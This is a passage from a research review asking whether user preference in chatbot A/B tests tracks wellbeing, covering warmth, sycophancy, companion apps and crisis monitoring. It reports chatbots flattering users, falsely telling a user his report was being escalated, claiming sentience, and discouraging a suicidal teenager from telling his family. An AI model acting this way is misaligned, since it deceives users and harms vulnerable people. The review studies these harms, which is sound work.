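They trained v on about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold one more likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and the trial used five values from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Steering is harder for users to override than a written instruction to be warm, though an instruction would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while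 steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal subjects and half debated government policy. Half also had a model with memory of their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

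Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every week, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of warm models over cold ones | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 7.4 points | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 points (could be chance) | Lead did not change |
| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 points | Fell for all models, faster for warm ones |
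| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose for all models, faster for warm ones |

Participants also completed questionnaires on general wellbeing, depression and anxiety, loneliness, and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined these into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Emotional health was the same with warm and cold models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. Social health was an estimated 0.04 standard deviations better with warm models, which could be chance. People clearly found the warm models more engaging, but the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect on emotional health.

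The subject of conversation made a slight difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, since they were no worse off than the group that had a single session, while the policy debaters were slightly better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time participants could have spent on something more beneficial. However, they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

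### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a phone without enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by sadness at the end of the week's conversations. With the warm models, liking declined over the month as wanting grew.

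A thumbs-up mostly reflects liking, but people may return to a chatbot either because they enjoy it or because they miss it. An update that made users want the chatbot more and like it less could therefore keep retention high, however long the company measured it. Tracking ratings and return visits together for a month would give some protection, since steady visits with falling ratings would suggest that users still wanted the chatbot but liked it less.

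A short test would miss most of the decline in how much users liked the warm models. Ratings of warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of cold ones rose by 0.19. At those rates, the warm models would still have led by about 9 points after seven daily sessions, more than twice their lead after 20. The trial ended before the lead disappeared, which would have taken about six weeks of weekday conversations in total if the trend had continued.

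Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth strength of 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. A company that tuned its model's warmth by A/B testing would therefore tend to settle near the strength that produced the most attachment, without intending to. The typical model released in 2025 already corresponded to a strength of about 0.28, according to the team's comparison of 100 models.

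Liking and wanting rose together in 45% of participants and fell together in 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues consider an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm model also discusses emotional subjects.

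The label "dependence" may be too strong. Kirk and colleagues based it on whether people's ratings rose or fell over four weeks, without any clinical assessment. Sadness grew mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and it is normal to feel a little sad when a month-long routine ends. In good friendships, too, excitement fades as attachment deepens. However, people also felt less understood as the month went on, which makes the pattern more worrying.

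In the trial's one test of behavior, participants could choose at the end to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. The trial also does not show how warmth affects return visits, because the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people to attend.

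### Advice that takes the user's side

HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was sycophantic as well as warm, and the two traits are hard to separate. Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector in the laboratory over a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used, and the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Other researchers have tested sycophancy more directly.

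*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is in 11 leading models. In response to questions from people seeking advice, the models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The questions included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

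They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight rounds.

After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior. The effects in the imagined quarrels were two to three times as large. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

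Yet participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. After the live conversation, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In an A/B test, this model would look like a clear improvement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much, so labeling the replies as AI-written would have done little to help.

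The experiments do not show whether anyone went on to repair a relationship, and readiness to apologize is not always good, since some people are in the right. The experiments may also show a larger effect of sycophancy than a company would see when choosing between two versions of its chatbot, because the company is more likely to compare a flattering model with a slightly less flattering one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism that made people more willing to apologize.

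Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 Americans, using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A second step stripped the neutral model's replies of any language that validated the user.

The first two studies compared what people want from advisers with what a sycophantic model provides. People said they looked to friends and family much more than to AI for understanding and validation. But the sycophantic model was better than the neutral one at providing both, and no better at providing practical information. In the third study, people who had just talked to the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and felt less need to talk about it further.

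In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, assigning each to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who had the neutral model, people with the sycophantic model felt more understood by the AI, found it more helpful and felt better after each conversation. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to the people closest to them.

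None of this improved their mood over the three weeks, and the sycophantic group became less satisfied with their contact with other people. They rated it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 standard deviations lower), even though they spent just as much time with others. The finding needs to be replicated, because satisfaction was one of several outcomes that the team had classed as exploratory.

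In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three models without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic model, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model were more likely to call its advice objective. People cited the usefulness of the advice about equally often whichever model they chose, so it does not explain why they chose one model over another.

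Asking users in A/B tests how helpful a reply was, instead of how much they liked it, might avoid rewarding a model for warmth, since Kirk and colleagues' warm models gained nothing on helpfulness. But helpfulness ratings can still reward flattery, because the sycophantic model did gain on them. Asking users why they prefer a model may reveal more, although a company would have to decide in advance which reasons count in an update's favor.

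In contrast to Cheng and colleagues' results, Ibrahim and colleagues also found, in a test of another 1,099 people, that one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral model did. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologize, but the result suggests that a good part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments depended on comparing flattery with criticism.

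### Voices, companions and going without

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four.

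People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all these measures. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, so this result, like a survey result, may only reflect that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a benefit or harm the size of those in the larger trials.

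Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by the third. The higher scores could mean that the app had made people more sociable, or equally that they felt more alone, because the questions were about whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now".

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether the daily activity had helped or harmed their relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71, but they did not score better on the separate questionnaire about social health. If a company asked users whether its chatbot was good for their relationships, their answers might therefore mainly reflect how humanlike they found it.

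*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing, for six weeks at several institutions. Participants had to use the app twice a week but averaged about three and a half days. By the sixth week, their positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group's. Loneliness fell in both groups during the semester, but faster among people with the app. A preference for a product, shown here by use beyond the required amount, can therefore accompany a real benefit, at least when the product is designed to improve wellbeing.

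In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants on their computers for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

People who went without chatbots for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. They spent about as much time working as the comparison group, and neither their mood nor their broader psychological wellbeing changed noticeably.

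Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The group that had gone without AI for longer also felt more competent and more in control of their choices, by 0.18 standard deviations each. These two feelings are close to the half of user wellbeing that questionnaires on mood, anxiety and loneliness don't cover. The differences in them had not been significant when the break ended, so a team that stopped measuring after two weeks would have missed them.

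Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this effect by giving the comparison group a one-day break. The sample included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. Still, participants had chosen to use ChatGPT every day, so anyone judging by a high return rate would have concluded that it served them all well, yet they were slightly less lonely without it.

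### Preference without benefit

The trials differ in what they changed and what they measured, but the results on wellbeing are fairly consistent.

| Trial | What differed | Length | Preference or use | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold model | 4 weeks | Warm model more engaging | No detectable difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral model | 3 weeks | Sycophantic model more helpful and understanding | Same mood, less satisfaction with social contact |
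| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and subject | 4 weeks | People chose how much to talk | No detectable difference between conditions |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | Equal use, which the researchers paid for | No detectable difference |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Wellbeing app or control | 6 weeks | More use than required | Better mood, less loneliness |
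| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 2 weeks | Participants were regular users | Less loneliness without AI, same mood |

Most of these results show that users preferred a model without benefiting from it, which is a different problem from preferring a model that harms them. If a warmer model leaves wellbeing unchanged, a company that releases it because users like it does them no harm on average. But the company has learned nothing about wellbeing from its A/B test, and it should decide on other grounds, such as enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, though this advantage faded too. If the company withheld the model, users would lose some pleasant conversations and little else that the trial could measure.

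If people prefer a model that harms them, a company that selects updates by user preference will keep making users worse off. The evidence on sycophancy comes closest to showing this. The sycophantic model was more popular, but it left people less satisfied with their friends and family and, in the shorter experiments, less willing to mend a quarrel. It did not lower their general mood. The fall in social satisfaction, 0.20 standard deviations, is small for one person but about four times the usual upper limit for the effects of social media ranking changes on broad outcomes.

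Even on the milder reading of these trials, flattery brought no lasting benefit that would offset its risks. A manager deciding about an update like HH can therefore expect users of a less sycophantic model to lose little beyond the pleasure of being told they are right. The trials give much less reason to hold back a model that is friendlier but no more sycophantic.

### Paid volunteers and older models

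When a trial pays people for regular use, it can't show whether they would have returned on their own, which is one of the things a release team most wants to know. In the Replika trial, people used the chatbot 6.60 days a week and the word games 6.62 days a week because they earned bonuses for regular use. Researchers can compare effects fairly by assigning use. If they instead let people come and go, they get a realistic return rate, but the people who stay may differ between models. An A/B test on a real product provides both a realistic return rate and a fair comparison if the company surveys everyone it assigned, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

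Assigned use is also artificial in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Five to ten minutes on a weekday is far less than some people spend with a chatbot, and a scheduled session differs from turning to one late at night after an argument. On the other hand, some participants had to discuss their feelings with an AI when they would never have chosen to.

The models were old by the time the results appeared. Meta released Llama-3.1-70B in 2024, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default five months before Ibrahim and colleagues began their studies. Newer models may flatter less, or more subtly, so the size of the effect in current chatbots could be quite different. But whether flattery makes people less content with their friends probably does not depend much on which model they use.

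Personalization has spread since then, and the evidence on it is mixed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations changed neither how much people liked it nor their wellbeing. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had AI models give 992 people relationship advice on five consecutive days. One model had access to past conversations, another had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent, useful and close the AI was, but mostly because they kept using it, whichever model they had. Without the third model, the team could easily have credited personalization with those changes. They designed the trial to study closeness, reliance and disclosure, so it can't show whether personalization is good for people.

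All the trials lasted six weeks or less. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness can change in that time, but losing a skill or a friendship may take much longer. Nearly all the outcomes were self-reported, so they will miss any harm that people don't recognize. The results are also averages, and a harm that affected one user in a thousand would have reached about two people in the largest trial.

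### Too few model changes to fit a line

Several of the trials can't help establish a trial-level association between preference and wellbeing. Some gave people Replika, a wellbeing app or two weeks without AI. These trials test whether people are better off with a product, whereas a release team is choosing between two versions of the same product. Cheng and colleagues did compare versions, but they measured judgments and intentions after a single exchange.

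That leaves four changes that researchers have tested over several weeks for effects on both preference and wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth and memory, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic and a challenging model with a neutral one. The total would be six if we added the two voices in Fang and colleagues' trial and treated how much people talked as a sign of preference.

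Even these changes are not fully separate. Kirk and colleagues' warm models were also more sycophantic, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared two of the changes with the same neutral group. The five strengths of warmth count as one change because they are doses of the same treatment.

Four or six points cannot establish an association. Suppose that researchers found a correlation of 0.9 between effects on preference and effects on wellbeing. The usual formula gives these margins of error:

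| Model changes tested | 95% confidence interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 86 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With four changes, even such a strong result would be compatible with a negative association. Meeting the standard that Germany's drug assessors set for a proven surrogate would take 86 changes, and more in practice, because the formula omits the error in each trial's measurements. Academic teams that run one or two trials a year will not reach that number, but a company that surveyed users in its A/B tests could.

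A few trials can still refute the general rule that a model people prefer must be better for them. In these trials, using more engaging models for a month didn't change people's emotional health. But the trials can't show how often people prefer a model that isn't better for them, because researchers chose traits they already suspected of being more attractive than beneficial. Estimating how often this happens would require the same kind of trial on ordinary improvements, such as more accurate medical answers or clearer explanations, which people may well both prefer and benefit from.

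## Observation of deployed chatbots: heavy users and rare harms

Even the largest trial of chatbot users followed only about 2,000 people for a month. Companies, doctors and reporters can observe far more people for far longer by studying those who already use chatbots, and can find harms that are too rare or too slow to show up in a trial. But nobody assigned these people to a chatbot at random, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused what happened to them.

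### Heavy users of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports a survey that 4,076 ChatGPT users answered in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from a random sample of people who used voice mode.

In a survey, power users were slightly more likely than other users to regard ChatGPT as a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group called it a friend. Most of the questions were about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so the survey can't be used to tell whether heavy users are worse off. In a trial that OpenAI and MIT ran alongside it, people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse.

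The team also used software to scan more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or using pet names, without any person reading them. Among about 6,000 power users, most showed a typical cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional content stayed level or declined for most power users but increased for a small minority. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

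A small group can dominate an engagement metric. Suppose that 90 users send 5 messages a day and 10 users send 100. The 10 heavy users send 69% of the 1,450 daily messages. If an update leads them to send 20% more and everyone else to send 10% less, the total rises by 11%, even though 90% of users have cut back. The next-day return rate avoids this distortion because it counts each person once, but it doesn't distinguish someone who asks one question a day from someone who talks to the chatbot all night. Some of the heaviest users may also be among the minority whom an update harms while average wellbeing rises.

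### Companionship on Character.AI

Character.AI users talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult American users. Each person's wellbeing score came from six questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging.

About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. They scored 0.48 lower than people who used chatbots just as intensely for other reasons (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). More intense use in general went with higher wellbeing, by 0.27 for each unit of intensity. The researchers then allowed the effect of intensity to differ between the two groups. Leaving out age, gender and other background facts, their equation was:

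wellbeing = constant + 0.30 × intensity − 0.40 × companionship − 0.31 × intensity × companionship

The companionship variable is 1 for people who gave companionship as their main reason and 0 for everyone else. Each additional unit of intensity goes with a wellbeing score 0.30 higher for everyone else, but for people seeking companionship the difference is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01. So heavy users seeking companionship were about as well off as light ones, while among other users the heavy ones were better off. A company that looked only at its overall average would conclude that more engagement goes with greater wellbeing, and would miss that this doesn't hold for people seeking companionship.

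This difference in slopes is less certain than the lower wellbeing of companionship users. When the team classified people by how they described their favorite chatbot, 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner", and their wellbeing was again lower, by 0.32, but the effect of intensity was the same for both groups. A third measure of companionship, based on conversations that 237 participants shared, was also associated with lower wellbeing but showed no clear difference in slopes.

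Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for their main result. People may habitually turn to chatbots instead of friends and become unhappier, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek a chatbot's company and use it heavily. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but there is some evidence for the second. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship on Character.AI. Similarly, in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who were lonelier at the start went on to have more emotional conversations.

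The encouraging result has the same problem. The intensity scale measures both how often people use chatbots and how proud they are of it, so contented people may score higher simply because they take more pride in their hobbies.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these rates meant 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, so if the rates have not changed, about 840,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week.

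These estimates are very sensitive to errors by the software that makes them. Suppose that 0.05% of users have symptoms, and the software detects 80% of them but also flags three in every 10,000 healthy users. It would flag 0.04% of users correctly and 0.03% wrongly, for a total of 0.07%. More than two in five of the flagged users would be healthy. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

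The figures also include people who would have been ill anyway. Nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year, and 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, according to National Alliance on Mental Illness figures quoted by Platformer. But a weekly count of visible symptoms leaves out people who are vulnerable but not yet ill. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

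Better estimates have been slow to arrive. *An Echo Chamber of One* (August 2026) still relied on OpenAI's 2025 figures. It called the scale of the problem unclear and noted that the figures cannot show whether users had psychosis or delusions connected with AI.

Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a review of records at a large medical center that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. In 61% of these cases, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis. A company that tried to protect vulnerable users by asking about past diagnoses would probably miss many of these patients. But a record will mention a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or a doctor asks, and a count of patients does not measure the risk to chatbot users.

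### What case reports can and cannot show

For their investigation of OpenAI, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager. ChatGPT sometimes told him to call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

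Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases. If hundreds of thousands of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, reporters could find 50 crises even if ChatGPT had caused none of them. But most families never speak to a reporter, so ChatGPT could also have caused far more than 50 crises.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analyzes 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Affected users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those, but they often disagreed about which brief accounts described a real delusion. The researchers present the accounts as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what causes it.

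In most of the 86 accounts that gave a starting date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released HH and let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. But ChatGPT was also gaining users, and the support group began collecting these accounts in August 2025, when people were probably most likely to report recent harm. The timing is a reason to investigate the two April changes, but it is weak evidence that they caused harm.

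Case reports are more useful for learning how a crisis unfolds. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who believed chatbots had harmed them. Software labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. In a third of the cases where someone admitted to thinking about violence, the reply was encouraging.

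Conversations also tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed may send more of them. Either way, an engagement metric would count these conversations among the most successful. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show how unusual this much flattery is. But it gives developers specific behaviors to test for, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious late in a long conversation.

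### How large an A/B test would have to be

Suppose an update raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%. Among 1.2 billion people, that would mean 360,000 more each week. A company that wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% level of significance, can calculate how many users it needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

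The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.0007 and p₂ = 0.0010, n is about 148,000. Smaller tests will usually miss the rise because they include so few cases.

| Users in each group | Expected cases, old version | Expected cases, new version | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 10 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 14 | 20 | 18% |
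| 100,000 | 70 | 100 | 63% |
| 148,000 | 104 | 148 | 80% |
| 500,000 | 350 | 500 | Over 99% |

The table assumes that the company identifies every case correctly. If half of the 0.07% were false alarms and only the real cases increased, by the same proportion as before, the company would need about 540,000 users in each group. OpenAI could easily find that many, but a company with 50,000 users could not, however carefully it chose which outcome to measure. If such a company's A/B test finds no increase in harm, that is very weak evidence that the update is safe for vulnerable people.

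Adding users to a test doesn't make up for ending it too soon. In Morrin and colleagues' sample, 64 accounts said how long the person had used the chatbot, typically a year. If delusions build up over months of conversation, a week-long test will find few of them, even with millions of participants.

### Monitoring after release

A company can keep looking for harm after it releases an update, and each source of warnings has its own blind spots.

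| Source of warnings | What it can catch | Likely delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaints | Obvious faults that annoy people | Hours or days | Faults that people enjoy |
| Automatic scanning of conversations | Distress that users put into words | Days, once the software exists | Anything users don't mention, such as a lost friendship |
| Accounts from relatives and support groups | Severe harm, including harm the user doesn't recognize | Months | Mild harm, and people who live alone |
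| Hospital records | Serious illness | Months or longer | People who never see a doctor |
| Repeated surveys of users | Gradual changes in mood or loneliness | Months | Rare harms, and harm users don't notice |

Complaints exposed the problem with HH within days, but OpenAI took months to deal with less obvious trouble. In March 2025, its leaders received strange emails from users, and its researchers published their findings about heavy users. The researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. Their criticism of the evidence was fair, but a reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needs much less evidence than withdrawing a model does.

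Detection software is useful only if a company runs it and acts on the results. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT from May 2025. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but the company was not yet searching for signs of distress when he received them.

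Brooks eventually realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Users who complain to the chatbot may believe they have warned the company when nobody there has heard from them.

OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but people still have to respond to what it finds. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (Pulitzer Center) describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures in alerts meant to warn parents when a teenager is in danger.

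Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In difficult test cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes cover only those dangers, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Detecting growing dependence this way would mean keeping records on many more people for months, which many users would reasonably consider an invasion of privacy.

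Voluntary reports work best for harms that people would not otherwise expect. Nearly half of the delusional cases in Morrin and colleagues' sample involved a belief that AI was conscious, and such a belief immediately leads a relative to suspect the chatbot. Few people would report an ordinary case of loneliness to an AI company, just as doctors would not have blamed torcetrapib for a few extra heart attacks among heart patients.

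If a company keeps a random group of users on the old version for a confirmatory study, it can also scan both groups' conversations with the same software. False alarms would matter less in this comparison if they were equally common in both groups. But a model that goes along with talk of spirits will draw more of it from healthy people too, which might make false alarms more common in its group. Clinicians would therefore need to review a sample of the flagged conversations from each version.

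Scanning would still miss someone who had stopped seeing friends and never mentioned it. A survey might find that person, but the people worst affected may not recognize the harm. In Morrin and colleagues' sample, 60% of the accounts from relatives and others described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of the users' own accounts. A company that wants to find such harm should also ask some users for permission to survey someone close to them.

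## Studies of judgment: what overriding a metric gains and costs

A company usually has to decide on an update using an A/B test and the opinions of people who have tried the new version, before it has any evidence about users' wellbeing. Trials have covered only a few kinds of model change, and monitoring tends to reveal slow harms months after release. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about HH, but one success is a weak argument for letting testers overrule a metric. For about seventy years, researchers have compared expert judgment with simple rules, and the experts have usually done worse.

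### Experts and formulas

A doctor or parole board can weigh the facts about someone informally, or put them into a formula that always weighs them the same way. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate over which method predicts more accurately. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 comparisons and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behavior and estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and most of the others were close to a tie.

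Even when a formula is only as accurate as human judgment, it is the better choice because it costs less and always gives the same answer for the same data. By this reasoning, a release team should choose its measurements, fix the weight of each one, and accept the result even when a team member dislikes it.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied what happens when people can ignore a formula's recommendation. Fifteen firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled job, similar to data entry or call-center work, introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions.

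The firms wanted workers who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than that of others at the same location hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Hoffman and colleagues also studied applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. If the managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test didn't measure, the reds they chose should have stayed longer.

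The firms' records did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where better-rated applicants turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that judgment may be worth more in skilled work. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added useful information not found in the applicants' CVs. Reading a chatbot's replies is probably closer to reviewing a proposal than to hiring for a call center.

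Bail judges do skilled work, but most of them also did badly when they overrode an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenience alone would not make a judge look worse. On average, the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by deciding at random.

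The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They had no more experience than their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after police arrested another released defendant for a violent crime. Testers could overreact in the same way after a scandal like HH and start to see flattery in every candidate.

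### Predicting the results of experiments

Testers who object to an update are predicting how it will affect people, and professionals are poor at such predictions. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analyzed predictions that 640 behavioral scientists had made in five studies and found that the scientists consistently overestimated effects.

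| What the scientists were predicting | Average prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
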